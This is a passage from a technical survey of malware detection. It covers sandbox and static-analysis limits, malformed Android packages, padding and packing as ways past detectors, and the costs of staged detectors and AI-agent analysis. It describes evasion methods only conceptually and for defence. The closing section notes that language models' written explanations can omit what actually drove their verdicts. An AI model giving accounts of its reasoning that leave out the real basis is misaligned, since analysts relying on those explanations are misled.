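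An execution trace can include operations that are not necessary to the harm. The eight calls to `get_time` ran and appear in the trace, but the script steals the credential just as well without them. Finding out which recorded operations are necessary requires tests like those Tong and colleagues ran on malicious PDFs.

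## Whether the analysis observes the malicious behaviour at all

An attacker who replaces `read_secret` with an equivalent call changes a feature, but the theft still leaves a trace that a better detector could recognise. If the toy script instead first checks for a certain banking program and exits when it is missing, a sandbox without that program records neither `read_secret` nor `send`. No choice of feature or model can then recover the data dependence, because it never occurred in the run.

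Missing observations can also undermine the monotone guarantee. If the features are counts and failed extraction leaves them all at zero, a monotone detector gives the program the lowest possible score.

### What static analysis cannot determine

Static analysis has the whole file to work with, but no procedure can correctly determine from the code what every program will do. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

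Informally, the argument starts with any harmless program P. A second program runs P and, once P has finished, sends the stored credential to a remote machine, so it steals the credential if and only if P finishes. A procedure that could always recognise credential theft could therefore always determine whether a program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The theorem doesn't prevent correct answers about particular programs, or even about most programs. Real computers have finite memory, so the question is decidable for them in principle, but they have far too many possible states to check. In practice, static tools approximate. Some include every call that might run, so their graphs contain calls that never run. Others include only the calls they can confirm, so they miss some that do run.

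Attackers can make the approximation worse by adding conditions that always have the same result. Quarkslab, a security company, gives the example of testing whether x(x + 1) is even, which is always true because one of two consecutive whole numbers must be even. A tool that cannot prove this has to treat both branches as possible, so the branch that never runs adds misleading code to the graph.

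In a packed Android app, static analysis recovers the calls of a small loader but none of the encrypted code that the loader unpacks. Some protection products instead translate the code into instructions for a virtual processor and add an interpreter to run them, so a static tool recovers the interpreter but not the program's own logic. In both cases the call graph may be accurate, but it describes the loader or interpreter rather than the program, as in the packing test where a static-graph model flagged almost every packed file.

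### Files that Android accepts and analysis tools reject

Static analysis also depends on reading a file the way the operating system does. An Android app is packaged as a ZIP archive containing its code, its resources and a manifest that lists its components and permissions. The archive describes each file twice, once beside the file and once in an index near the end. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Android uses only the index, while common analysis tools read both descriptions and rely on the two matching. If they conflict, the app can still install and run, but the tools may fail to extract the manifest, which causes later steps of the analysis to fail too.

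*Unpacking the Unpackable* (2026), by the security company Cleafy, reports malformed packages in more than 3,000 Android malware samples, including some from the TeaBot, TrickMo and SpyNote families. Some packages have conflicting archive records, while others have a damaged manifest or file names that analysis tools cannot handle. Cleafy had earlier been unable to classify one sample because its package was malformed, and later linked it to TrickMo.

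Cleafy doesn't explain how it arrived at the count, and such counts can include many files that don't work. *Unsupported Compression Methods Enable Android Malware to Bypass Detection* (Ortega, 2023) describes a search of public app collections that found 3,300 samples with one kind of malformation. Most were too corrupted for Android to load, and only 71, or about 2%, were malicious apps that loaded properly. In its company's detection data from June 2023 to June 2024, Unit 42 found almost 9,200 malicious packages with conflicting records. The three counts come from different collections and cover different malformations, so comparing them doesn't show whether the technique is spreading.

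Analysts can repair many of these files. Cleafy studied more than 70 samples and built Malfixer, a tool that rewrites a malformed package so that ordinary analysis tools can read it, but a new kind of malformation may need a new repair. Analysis tools that read packages exactly as Android does would be a more general solution, but Android versions differ. Ortega notes that packages with the malformation in that search do not install on versions before Android 9 but work on later ones.

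Windows has the same problem. *Lost in the loader* (Nisi, Graziano and colleagues, 2021) is the first systematic study of how operating systems, analysis tools and antivirus software differ in reading Windows programs. The detector PDFRate similarly read PDF files differently from the software that opens them, because it failed to recognise re-encoded names.

### What one run leaves out

A malformed or packed app still has to run on the victim's device, so dynamic analysis can record behaviour that static analysis misses. But each run records only one path through the program, and a program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has about a million possible paths.

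Sandbox runs usually last a few minutes, so a program that waits an hour before acting will seem harmless. Other programs need something the sandbox lacks. Kaya and colleagues describe the launcher for Roblox, a legitimate game platform. In one sandbox it created a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet access. In another it downloaded game files. On users' computers it also appeared to start games, which it did not do in either sandbox.

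Malware can also lose its dependencies. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the malicious program kuaizip that seems to have stopped working properly in April 2018. It still performed actions on the computer but could no longer download the programs it had previously fetched. An analyst who first ran it in May would have missed those downloads.

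What the analysis observes also depends on the machine's configuration. The Ramnit worm tries to gain administrator rights through a flaw in Windows 7, and this creates many mutexes, which are markers that programs use to coordinate their work. It skips this step if it already has those rights or is running on another version of Windows. A detector trained on Windows 7 traces could learn to rely on the mutexes and then miss Ramnit on many other machines.

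Malware may also evade sandboxes on purpose, and Kaya and colleagues cite an estimate that 40–80% of it does.

### How much behaviour varies across real machines

Avllazagaj and colleagues measured this variation on users' own computers. They used 7.6 million execution traces that an antivirus company had recorded on 5.4 million Windows machines during 2018. Users had started the programs in the normal course of their work, and the company did not yet know which ones were malicious. The researchers later used VirusTotal to identify 2,424 malicious programs, 1,621 potentially unwanted ones (such as intrusive advertising software) and 22,443 benign ones, each of which had run on at least ten machines.

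For each program, they counted the actions in every run, such as creating a file or changing a registry setting. They then calculated the interquartile range of the counts (the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles) across runs from the same week. Unlike the standard deviation, this measure is hardly affected by a few unusually long or short runs. The table shows the median interquartile range for each class of program.

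| Actions counted | Malicious | Unwanted | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 59 | 19.25 | 8 |
| File creations | 33.9 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Registry changes | 7.5 | 3 | 1 |

An average trace contained about 150 actions, so a range of 59 is large. A program that does more has more room to vary, but the variation is also considerable in relative terms. For at least half of the malware, 30% of the actions in one run did not appear on other machines.

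Complete file names, registry keys and command lines varied even more, and were almost never the same on every machine, even for benign programs. Some of this variation is trivial, since a file's location may include the user's name. But benign programs usually reused the same names when they ran again on the same machine, whereas at least half of the malware did not. A detector that relies on exact names from one sandbox run is therefore likely to miss the same malware on other machines.

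Traces can vary and still contain the malicious behaviour. Kaya and colleagues searched traces of the WannaCry ransomware for well-known signs of infection and found at least one in 97.7% of the traces from users' computers. This check was possible because WannaCry is unusually well documented. For most malware families, nobody has a reliable list of the actions that a complete attack should produce.

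### From the sandbox to users' computers

Kaya and colleagues tested how much these differences affect learned detectors. They used about a million of the traces from users' computers, produced by 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs. They also collected reports from two commercial sandboxes on about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from 2017 and 2018. They converted all the traces to one format and kept only the kinds of action that the antivirus company had also recorded. They trained the detectors on programs that had appeared before April 2018 and tested them on later ones.

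The researchers tried three kinds of neural network. The table shows results for the best one, which uses counts of short sequences in the trace. The threshold in each test allowed 1% false positives. Random guessing at that rate would catch 1% of the malware.

| Training traces | Test traces | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| First sandbox | First sandbox | 95.0% |
| First sandbox | Second sandbox | 70.4% |
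| First sandbox | Users' computers | 16.7% |
| Users' computers | Users' computers | 49.5% |

Each figure is an average over the 20 versions of the network that did best on that test, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. A developer with only sandbox data could not choose versions this way. Choosing them by their results in the first sandbox lowered detection on users' computers from 16.7% to 11.2%.

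Part of the drop from 95% is due to the mix of malware, not to behaviour. Antivirus products check signatures and static features first, so a behavioural detector on a user's computer receives only the programs that those checks could not settle. When the researchers matched the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to that on users' computers, detection fell from 93.2% to 63.2%. The starting figure is below 95% because they used the versions that did best on users' computers. Harder families therefore account for 30 points of the 76.5-point gap between the sandbox and users' computers. The true share could be larger, since programs from the same family can also differ in difficulty.

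Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the environments. WannaCry traces from the first sandbox had an average distance of 0.16 from one another, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.44 between traces from different users' computers and 0.67 between sandbox and user traces. The researchers also found more than 100 sandbox-specific shortcuts. For example, a file name apparently related to the Sogou web browser appeared in 9% of the first sandbox's training samples, all of them malicious. On users' computers, it appeared in 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious.

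Training on users' traces nearly tripled the detection rate, although this training set had only about 500 malicious programs and the first sandbox's had 46,400. Detection was still improving as the researchers added data, so an antivirus company with more traces could probably do better than 49.5%. Some test labels may also have been wrong. Leaving out programs that only a minority of antivirus products flagged raised the rate to 66.9%, but a deployed detector has to classify those programs too.

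These results cover Windows programs from 2018 and one company's customers, and the traces contain no network activity, so the exact rates may not hold for current detectors. But the results are strong evidence that a high score in one sandbox can greatly overstate performance on users' computers.

### More runs and more paths

The most direct remedy is to run each program on several machines. Avllazagaj and colleagues split file names into pieces and kept those that appeared in a malicious program's traces but not in benign ones. Pieces from one machine matched an average of 82% of the program's other runs. Pieces from three machines matched about 90%, and further machines added little. Command lines needed about four machines and file locations about seven. Repeating a run three or four weeks later also helped, though less than using another machine.

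These were real machines with different users and software, and a set of similar sandboxes would probably add less. When Kaya and colleagues trained on both of their sandboxes, detection on users' computers reached at most 17.5%, barely more than with one. They also trained the network to represent two traces of the same program similarly, which should discourage it from using features specific to one environment. With this training, detection rose from 20.0% to 21.6% on users' computers for an improved version of the sandbox-trained model, and from 50.6% to 51.8% for the model trained on users' traces. With about 400 malicious test programs, each gain is roughly half a dozen files.

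Another option, which Kaya and colleagues tested, is a filter that rejects traces unlike those from the first sandbox, so the detector gives no verdict on them. At its strictest setting, the filter rejected 68% of the malicious traces from users' computers and 46% of the benign ones. The detector still caught only 25.6% of the remaining malicious traces.

Emulation reduces the computation needed for repeated runs, but an emulator has to imitate every system function that a program relies on, and the analysis may fail if one is missing. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which an emulation-based detector could not process 39% of the files in one collection and 45% in another.

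Other methods look for paths that an ordinary run would miss. Multipath exploration returns to a decision and follows the other branch. Symbolic execution treats unknown inputs as variables and finds which values would lead to a particular call. For the toy script, it could show that `send` runs only if the banking program is present, without needing a machine that has it. Avllazagaj and colleagues consider both methods too slow for large collections.

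Monitoring programs as they run on users' computers avoids the artificial environment, but by then the malware is already running. The detectors that Kaya and colleagues studied classify complete traces, so they would recognise ransomware only after it had finished. A detector that intervenes earlier has less information, so the researchers regard their results as an upper limit on how well early detection could work.

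### Treating failed extraction as a warning sign

If attackers deliberately make the analysis fail, a detector could count the failure as evidence of malice, but Demetrio points out in *Pick Two* that legitimate programs can crash the analysis too.

Ponte and colleagues measured how many false alarms this rule would cause. Their detector, SLIFER, checks each file with signatures, then MalConv, then a decision-tree model using EMBER features, and finally a neural network that takes emulation reports as input. It stops as soon as one stage raises an alarm. If a stage cannot process a file, the file moves to the next stage. The table compares two ways of handling files whose analysis fails.

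| Collection | Result | Failures count as benign | Failures count as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Malware caught | 94% | 97% |
| First | Benign files flagged | 4.1% | 38% |
| Second | Malware caught | 89% | 96% |
| Second | Benign files flagged | 6.4% | 26% |

The first collection had about 5,000 malicious and 3,446 benign files. Counting failures as malicious would catch roughly 150 more malicious files but add nearly 1,200 false alarms. In the second collection, with 17,500 malicious and 10,000 benign files, it would catch about 1,200 more malicious files and add nearly 2,000 false alarms. Benign files are far more common in everyday use, so the ratio of false alarms to extra detections would be higher there.

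Most of these failures came from emulation, but static extraction can cause the same problem. For the decision-tree model alone, counting failures as malicious raised the false positive rate in the first collection from 0.41% to 12%, while the detection rate rose only from 91% to 92%.

Ponte and colleagues recommend counting a file as benign if no stage raises an alarm, even when some stages failed. This keeps false alarms down but helps an attacker who can make a stage fail. The other stages offer some protection. MalConv does not parse the file's structure, so it can always return a score, but suitable padding can defeat it. The rule lowers detection more for some kinds of malware than for others. In the second collection, SLIFER caught 52% of keyloggers, which record what a user types, but would have caught 81% if failures had counted as malicious.

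The specific reason an analysis fails may be more informative than the fact that it failed. Hatching, which runs a public sandbox, has added signatures that flag malformed Android packages. Legitimate developers have little reason to create conflicting archive records, except perhaps to make an app harder to copy. But the counts from Cleafy and Unit 42 cover only malware, so they don't show how many legitimate apps such a rule would flag.

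Legitimate apps are packed too, at rates that vary widely between stores. Quarkslab reports a search of nearly 2.5 million Android apps for traces of known protection products, which found packers in about 10% of recent malware, 0.59% of apps on Google Play and 43% of apps on Huawei's AppGallery. The search could miss unfamiliar packers, so the true rates may be higher. Packing was about 17 times as common in recent malware as on Google Play, but about four times as common on AppGallery as in recent malware. A rule that flagged every packed app would therefore flag more than two in five apps on AppGallery.

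## What each representation can express and what it costs to extract

After an analysis records the malicious behaviour, the detector has to turn that record into features. Each representation keeps some differences between programs and discards others. Representations that keep more usually take longer to compute, so designers have to decide which ones are worth the time.

### Which programs each representation can separate

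A detector always gives the same score to two programs with the same representation. The table lists six representations of an execution trace, each with an invented pair of programs that it separates but the representations above it do not.

| Representation | Pair of programs that it separates |
|---|---|
| Presence of calls | One calls `send`, and the other never does |
| Counts of calls | One reads a single saved password, and the other reads 500 |
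| Short sequences (adjacent pairs) | One asks the user before it reads and sends a credential, and the other asks afterwards |
| Full call order | One reads a credential and later sends a message, and the other sends the message first |
| Dependence graph | Both read a credential, but one sends it and the other sends a greeting |
| Data flow through the run | The same as the previous pair, except that both encrypt the message with their own code before sending it |

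For the pair that differs only in full call order, suppose that the two traces are

`wait`, `read_secret`, `wait`, `send`, `wait`

`wait`, `send`, `wait`, `read_secret`, `wait`

Both traces contain the same four adjacent pairs of calls, once each, so a detector that records only adjacent pairs cannot tell them apart. Only the first program could have sent the credential, because the second had not yet read it when it sent data. A detector that records sequences of three calls could distinguish these traces, but not if both programs called `wait` twice wherever they now call it once.

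A dependence graph can separate the malicious toy script from the harmless version that sends a greeting, which even the full call order cannot do. Bertrand Van Ouytsel defines the graph's nodes as calls and its edges as flows of information between them, so only the malicious script's graph has an edge from `read_secret` to `send`.

Detectors that infer these edges by matching values miss an edge if the program encrypts the credential with its own code. To find it, the analysis has to follow the data through the program's instructions.

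Dependence graphs usually leave out the order of unrelated calls, which some simpler representations keep, so they may not separate a program that asks the user before acting from one that asks afterwards. Leaving out this order is also why inserted calls do little damage to a dependence.

Some malicious and benign programs look identical even with perfect knowledge of the data flow. A backup tool and a credential stealer may both read a credential, encrypt it and send it to a remote machine. They differ in who controls that machine and whether the user agreed. A trace may contain the machine's address but not its owner, and it may miss the user's agreement if that was given days earlier, when installing the tool. The detector therefore needs information from outside the run, such as the reputation of the address or the publisher's digital signature. Both are correlational. A new address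 has no reputation, and an attacker may have stolen a valid signing certificate. Tracing behaviour reduces the number of cases in which a detector has to rely on such evidence, but cannot eliminate them.

### How size and computation grow

Windows has no more than about 350 system calls, according to *A Quantitative Study of Accuracy in System Call-Based Malware Detection* (Canali, Lanzi and colleagues, 2012). The table uses that number and a trace of 10,000 calls.

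| Representation | Size | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | 350 values of 0 or 1 | One pass through the trace |
| Counts | 350 numbers | One pass |
| Sequences of three | At most 9,998 in the trace, out of about 43 million possible | One pass, then a lookup for each sequence |
| Full call order | 10,000 entries | One pass to store, but up to 100 million steps to align two traces |
| Dependence graph | Up to about 50 million edges | A search for shared values between calls |
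| Data flow | Labels for the data in memory | An update for almost every instruction |

Presence and count vectors have a fixed size however long the program runs. A trace of M calls contains only M − n + 1 sequences of length n, but with 350 distinct calls there are 350ⁿ possible sequences. Giving each one its own feature would require 122,500 features for pairs and about 43 million for triples, so detectors keep only some sequences or let several share a feature.

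Including arguments enlarges the vocabulary much further, since a call that opens a file becomes a different item for every file name. According to *Malware Detection based on API Calls*, methods that add arguments are more precise, but they use many more features and are more likely to overfit, meaning they learn details of the training files that do not carry over to others.

To build a dependence graph in the simplest way, the detector compares every event with every other. The first event has n − 1 partners, the second has n − 2 that it has not yet met, and so on, which gives

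n(n − 1)/2

comparisons. For 10,000 events, this is 49,995,000. Each comparison may itself take many steps, as when the detector searches two sets of arguments for any five characters in common.

The detector can avoid most of this work by using an index that lists the events that used each value, so that it compares only events that share a value. Partly for this reason, extraction is usually quick in practice, with a median of 0.141 seconds in tests by Bettaieb and colleagues. But an index helps less when thousands of events use the same value, such as a common folder name, because every pair of those events is then a possible edge.

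The long cases matter because an attacker can create them. Padding a trace from 10,000 to 100,000 events with harmless calls makes a count take ten times as long but raises the number of pairwise comparisons a hundredfold, to about five billion. Bettaieb and colleagues abandoned any graph that took more than 900 seconds to extract. With a limit like this, padding could leave a detector with no graph, even if every dependence in the program remained intact.

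Following the data itself requires taint tracking. The analysis labels the credential when the program reads it, and whenever an instruction copies or combines labelled data, the result gets the label. If labelled data reaches `send`, the analysis reports a flow, even if the program has encrypted the data. A program may execute millions of instructions between two system calls, so tracking labels takes far more computation than recording the calls. Taint tracking can also miss information that passes through a decision. For example, a program could send 1 if the first letter of a password is "a" and 0 otherwise, and the analysis may label neither number because neither is copied from the password.

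Canali and colleagues left data flow out of their experiments because collecting it requires a special environment to run the program and slows the program considerably. They considered data flow valuable in a laboratory but usually impractical on a user's machine.

### An early test of richer models

Canali and colleagues noticed that earlier studies of behavioural detectors all reported good results despite using very different representations. Most of these detectors had been tested on only a few benign programs. One well-known graph-based detector was tested on six, each of which ran for at most two minutes. They therefore tested 215 models on the same data, with more than 220 million signatures in total.

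They varied two things separately. The first was the basic item, which they called an atom. An atom was either a system call or an "action", such as reading a file, that stands for a group of similar system calls. Each kind came with or without arguments. The second was the structure of a signature. A bag requires certain atoms to occur in any order, an n-gram requires them to occur consecutively, and a tuple requires them to occur in order with anything in between, like the ordered subsequence in the toy trace. (The terms vary between papers. *Exploiting Latent Attack Semantics for Intelligent Malware Detection* (2017) uses "bag" for a histogram, which also records how often each item occurs.)

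The researchers extracted signatures from sandbox traces of 6,000 malicious programs. They discarded any signature that matched one of 36 benign programs in the same sandbox, or the normal activity on nine real users' computers. They tested the remaining signatures on a tenth user's computer and on 1,200 other malicious programs, and repeated the process so that each of the ten computers served as the test once. A model raised an alarm when a program matched more than a chosen number of signatures.

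The table shows the share of malware detected when 1% of benign applications caused a false alarm. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Structure | System calls | System calls with arguments | Actions | Actions with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bags | 12.8% | 43.3% | – | 97.3% |
| N-grams | 4.1% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 45.9% |
| Tuples | – | 28.0% | – | 99.2% |

Arguments improved detection in every structure. Requiring the atoms to appear in a certain order raised detection only from 97.3% to 99.2% for actions with arguments, and lowered it from 43.3% to 28.0% for system calls with arguments. Requiring the atoms to be consecutive cut detection by more than half for actions with arguments. Longer signatures helped up to about ten atoms, beyond which they mostly overfitted the training malware.

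A more specific signature can even cause more false alarms. Suppose a malicious program performs the actions A, B, C, D, E and a benign one performs C, A, B, E, D, B, C. The pairs AB and BC occur in both, so the method discards them and keeps only CD and DE. The triple ABC occurs only in the malicious program, so the method keeps it. A new benign program that performs A, B and C in a row then triggers a false alarm in the model that uses triples, but not in the one that uses pairs. A triple is stricter than the pairs it contains, but the method may keep the triple even when it would reject those pairs.

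Richer signatures also took longer to build. Extracting n-grams of plain system calls from the 6,000 traces took 20 minutes on the researchers' two computing clusters, while extracting tuples of system calls with arguments took almost two days. Matching five million signatures on a desktop computer used about 1 GB of memory.

The near-perfect scores need caution because all the malware ran in a sandbox, whereas the benign test programs ran on users' own computers. Removing signatures that matched 36 benign sandbox programs would have eliminated some traces of the sandbox, but Kaya and colleagues later found more than 100 sandbox-specific shortcuts in a much larger collection. Library loading also dominated detection in the good models that used actions. A library's name can indicate what a program can do, but it can just as easily identify the tools its author used. So the arguments that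 helped most may have been statistical features inside an execution trace.

The experiment is still good evidence that more structure does not reliably improve detection, since all the models used the same traces. It does not show whether dependence graphs would have done better, because the researchers did not test any and none of the malware was built to evade these models.

Evidence from early dependence graphs is limited. *Detecting Malicious Code by Exploiting Dependencies of System-call Groups* (2014) reports that a detector based on such graphs caught 91.3% of 2,630 malicious programs, with a false positive rate of 13.7%. The test included only 33 benign programs, so each one misclassified adds about three percentage points to that rate.

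### Adding fields instead of edges

A detector can also describe each event in more detail and leave the links between events to the model. *Whetstones* (Luo, 2026) does this for Linux programs. Its detector records each event as eight fields, covering details such as the process, its parent, the destination, the kind of path involved and the time since the previous event. A small neural network learns which values normally go together and scores each field by how surprising its value is. In one context, a shell started by the Python interpreter scored 10.52, while the same shell started by another shell scored 0.07.

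A path field matters when malware tries to persist, or arrange to run again later. One program may add a scheduled job and another a background service, and both can do so by writing a file. The two writes look identical if the record contains only the type of call, but adding the kind of path can separate them. Luo grouped 80 labelled attack sequences by similarity into 22 clusters, including separate ones for changes to scheduled jobs, background services and user accounts.

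Each field needs its own alarm threshold. When Luo used only the highest score in each event, a rare but harmless value in one field could hide an anomaly in another. A different type of neural network did about as well on the same records, which suggests the choice of fields mattered more than the choice of model.

Detailed records also depend more on the machine. With thresholds set on one physical computer, the detector had a false alarm rate of 92% on virtual machines. The records differed most in timing, parent processes and paths. New thresholds for each machine reduced the rate to 12%, and training on several machines reduced it to 9.5%. After 20 minutes of recording normal activity on each new machine, it fell to 3.84%. The full system then caught 93% of the activity of an adaptive attack program that Luo built. Extraction times therefore don't include all the work that the extra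 detail requires, because someone also has to make sure that each new machine is clean during those 20 minutes.

Luo also proposes a graph that links events through parent processes, files and network connections. An attacker could change the timing of events or insert other events without breaking these links. Luo expects the graph to need more recording and computation, and has not yet measured how well it works.

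### Making graphs smaller

Large graphs are slow to process and hard for an analyst to interpret, so *Explainable Malware Detection through Integrated Graph Reduction and Learning Techniques* (Mohammadian, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) reduces the graph before a neural network classifies it. Two common ways to do this are sparsification, which removes edges or nodes that seem unimportant, and coarsening, which merges several nodes into one.

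*Evaluating Behavior Graph Reduction Strategies for Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection* (Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues, 2025) compared five strategies of these two kinds on graphs from running Windows programs. Several strategies made the graphs much smaller and quicker to extract without a significant loss of accuracy. Merging calls by the action they perform also kept the detector more robust against mimicry attacks, which make a malicious program's graph resemble a benign one.

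The toy script shows why this could work. If the detector merges `read_secret` and `read_secret_ex` into one node called "read a credential", replacing one call with the other leaves the graph unchanged. Harmless calls to `get_time` and similar functions also merge into a single node, however many the attacker inserts. If 10,000 events reduce to 50 kinds of action, the graph has at most 1,225 pairs of different nodes. Actions with arguments were also the most successful atoms in Canali and colleagues' tests, although the malware there was not designed to evade the models.

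Merging nodes can remove the distinction that justified building a graph. Suppose one program reads a credential to log in to its own server and sends usage statistics to an advertiser, while another sends the credential to the advertiser and the statistics to its own server. If all network transmissions are merged into one node, the two programs have the same graph. Including the destination in the node would preserve the difference, but the graph would grow with every new address. Merging also protects against substitution only if the merging rule recognises the equivalent call.

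### Cheap tests first

A staged detector applies quick tests to every file and slow ones only to the files that need them. Detectors differ in how they choose those files. Bettaieb and colleagues recommend executing a file only when its static features give an inconclusive result. SLIFER, the staged detector by Ponte and colleagues, sends every file that has not triggered an alarm to the next stage, even if the earlier stages classified it as harmless with high confidence.

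The table shows the average number of seconds per file for each part of SLIFER and for the whole detector.

| Part | Malicious files | Benign files |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 0.029 | 0.065 |
| MalConv | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Decision trees with EMBER features | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Emulation and neural network | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Whole detector | 0.20 | 6.3 |

SLIFER saves a great deal of time on malware because its early stages catch most of it, but it saves none on benign files because they have to pass through every stage. Benign files take 6.3 seconds on average, which is more than the sum of the stages' average times, probably because emulation times vary so widely that a few slow files can shift an average. If 1% of files were malicious, the overall average would be 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 6.3, or about 6.2 seconds.

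The extra time spent on emulation improved detection little. On the first collection, emulation left the detection rate unchanged and raised the false positive rate by 1.6 percentage points. On the second, it raised the detection rate by one point and the false positive rate by 0.6. Under SLIFER's rule, a later stage can add alarms but cannot cancel them, so adding a stage cannot lower the false positive rate.

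Emulation was more useful against padding. Ponte and colleagues added sections of benign content to malicious files until the decision-tree model no longer flagged them, which worked for 388 files. The full SLIFER system still caught 86% of these. That fell to 76% without emulation and 71% without signatures. Some of the added content triggered signatures, for example because it contained traces of a packer that malware also uses. This protection was partly luck, since the researchers had not chosen the content to avoid signatures. Padding also disabled some signatures that apply only to files below a certain size.

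### An expected-cost example

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose that a static test takes c₁ = 0.03 seconds, a sandbox run takes c₂ = 240 seconds, and a share u of the files goes to the sandbox. The expected time per file is

c₁ + u × c₂

If the static test takes 0.03 seconds per file and the 5% of files it is uncertain about each spend 240 seconds in the sandbox, the average time per file is 0.03 + 0.05 × 240 = 12.03 seconds, almost all of it from the sandbox. Making the static test twice as fast would save an average of 0.015 seconds per file, while reducing the uncertain share from 5% to 4% would save 2.4 seconds.

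Now suppose that 100,000 files arrive, of which 1,000 are malicious. The static test sorts them as follows.

| Static result | Malicious files | Benign files |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently malicious | 850 | 50 |
| Uncertain | 100 | 4,900 |
| Confidently benign | 50 | 94,050 |

Assume the sandbox detects 90% of the malware it receives and flags 1% of the benign files. If only uncertain files go to the sandbox, it catches another 90 malicious files, for a total of 940. Of the 60 missed, 50 never reached the sandbox, so even a perfect sandbox could not raise the total above 950. The 50 benign files with a confident malicious verdict are also final errors, because no later stage reviews them.

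With SLIFER's rule, every file without an alarm goes to the sandbox, including those with a confident benign result.

| | Run only uncertain files | Run every file without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Files run | 5,000 | 99,100 |
| Average time per file | 12.0 s | 237.9 s |
| Malware caught | 940 | 985 |
| False alarms | 99 | about 1,040 |

The second rule catches 45 more malicious files, but it takes almost 20 times as long and raises ten times as many false alarms. It still cannot correct the 50 false alarms from the static test. SLIFER can use this rule because its emulation takes seconds, but a similar detector with a full sandbox could not process many files.

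Padding makes the first rule look worse. If an attack moves 400 of the 850 detected malicious files from "confidently malicious" to "confidently benign", the total caught falls from 940 to 540. The sandbox never runs those files, even though the padding may not have changed their behaviour. If the same attack moves them only to "uncertain", the sandbox catches 360 of them and the total falls only to 900. A staged detector therefore depends on its first model becoming unsure when it is wrong, which an ordinary accuracy score does not measure.

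A defender could also run a random 1% of the files that the first stage confidently labels benign, which would add about 2.3 seconds to the average time per file. This would find a missed malicious file in fewer than half of batches before the attack and about four per batch after it. It would catch few of the malicious files, but it would show that the first stage had started to fail.

### Symbolic execution

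Symbolic execution can build a dependence graph that covers many paths through a program. At each decision that depends on an unknown input, it splits into two states, one for each outcome, and records the condition that leads to each. A solver then checks whether any input could satisfy all the conditions on a path. The graph consists of the calls on the possible paths and the data that passes between those calls.

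The number of states can double at every decision. If checking one path takes a hundredth of a second, the million or so paths through a program with 20 independent decisions take roughly three hours. With 30 decisions, the billion or so paths take about four months. Loops can add decisions without limit. These times are illustrative, since solvers can discard impossible paths early and a difficult condition can take much longer to check.

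Bertrand Van Ouytsel and Legay (2022) identify the computation needed to build the graph as one of the two main problems with using symbolic execution for malware detection. A complete graph would require computing every state the program could reach, which they call too cumbersome. In a later talk, Bertrand Van Ouytsel adds that the tool also needs a model of the environment, including what the system functions called by the program might return. If that model is missing or incorrect, the tool can miss a real path or follow one that does not exist.

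In practice, symbolic execution explores only some of the paths. The resulting graph is more complete than one from a single run, but a missing edge from `read_secret` to `send` still doesn't prove that the program never sends the credential.

### AI agents

AI agents can combine several of these methods. An agent based on a language model can read a program's recovered code, choose tools and explain what the program does. It could also consider context that a dependence graph leaves out, such as whether a program that uploads credentials is presented as a backup tool.

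Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* reports a demonstration in which a group of agents spent 46 minutes on one malicious program of modest size with no serious defences against analysis. That is about 11 times as long as a four-minute sandbox run and 100,000 times as long as extracting a typical static table. At that speed, keeping up with VirusTotal's 1.8 million daily samples would take 57,500 such groups working around the clock. It is hard to generalise from a single demonstration, and newer agents may be much faster, but even a hundredfold improvement would leave them far slower than static extraction.

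The agent compares more favourably with human analysts. According to Help Net Security, a trained analyst may need hours to weeks to confirm whether a program is malicious. An agent could therefore be worthwhile as a final stage. If one file in 1,000 reached it, 46 minutes per analysis would add 2.8 seconds to the average time per file, less than a quarter of what the sandbox adds in the example above.

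Like any later stage, an agent in that position never examines a file that an earlier stage has confidently cleared. Padding can also directly increase the resources the agent needs. Help Net Security notes that malware authors deliberately enlarge their files to slow analysis, and that a single program can exceed 40 GB. An agent that must choose which parts of such a file to read could miss the harmful part, much as a network with an input limit does.

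## Whether language models that read code follow behaviour or wording

A language model can describe the toy script as taking a stored credential and sending it to a remote machine. That description includes the data dependence that simpler detectors miss. But a model can describe a program correctly and still base its verdict on something else, such as a variable name that often appears in malware.

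Two changes to the script would help tell these cases apart. Renaming everything and adding unused text changes the wording but not the theft, so a model that follows behaviour should still classify the script as malicious. Making `send` transmit a greeting stops the theft but leaves the wording almost unchanged, so the same model should now classify the script as benign. Researchers have mostly tested the first kind of change.

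### Descriptions and verdicts

Some systems use a language model only to explain a verdict that a separate classifier has already reached. The detector in *What Malware Actually Does* first classifies a program from counts taken from a sandbox run. It then gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 the verdict, the confidence score and a list of the processes, functions, files and network addresses seen during the run, and the model writes an explanation. The prompt restricts the model to observed behaviour, which should make it less likely to invent details, but the explanation may still stress behaviours that hardly influenced the classifier.

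*MARS* (2026) reverses the order. The language model produces claims about a program's behaviour, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed rule outside the model turns them into a score. An analyst can inspect the claims and recalculate the score. The paper points out that this does not make the claims correct or reveal why the model produced them, and that another run may produce different claims. It cites Turpin and colleagues, who found that models' written explanations can omit factors that influenced the answer.

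A language model's description of code can also be accurate without being the basis of the verdict. *AsmRAG* (2026) reaches its verdict by comparing a program's functions with those of known programs and taking a vote among the closest matches. To check the accompanying explanations, the researchers split 500 of them into 2,148 claims and had another language model compare each claim with the program's instructions. That model rated 91.1% of the claims as fully supported and 6.3% as partly supported, and human experts largely agreed with its ratings on a sample of 200.

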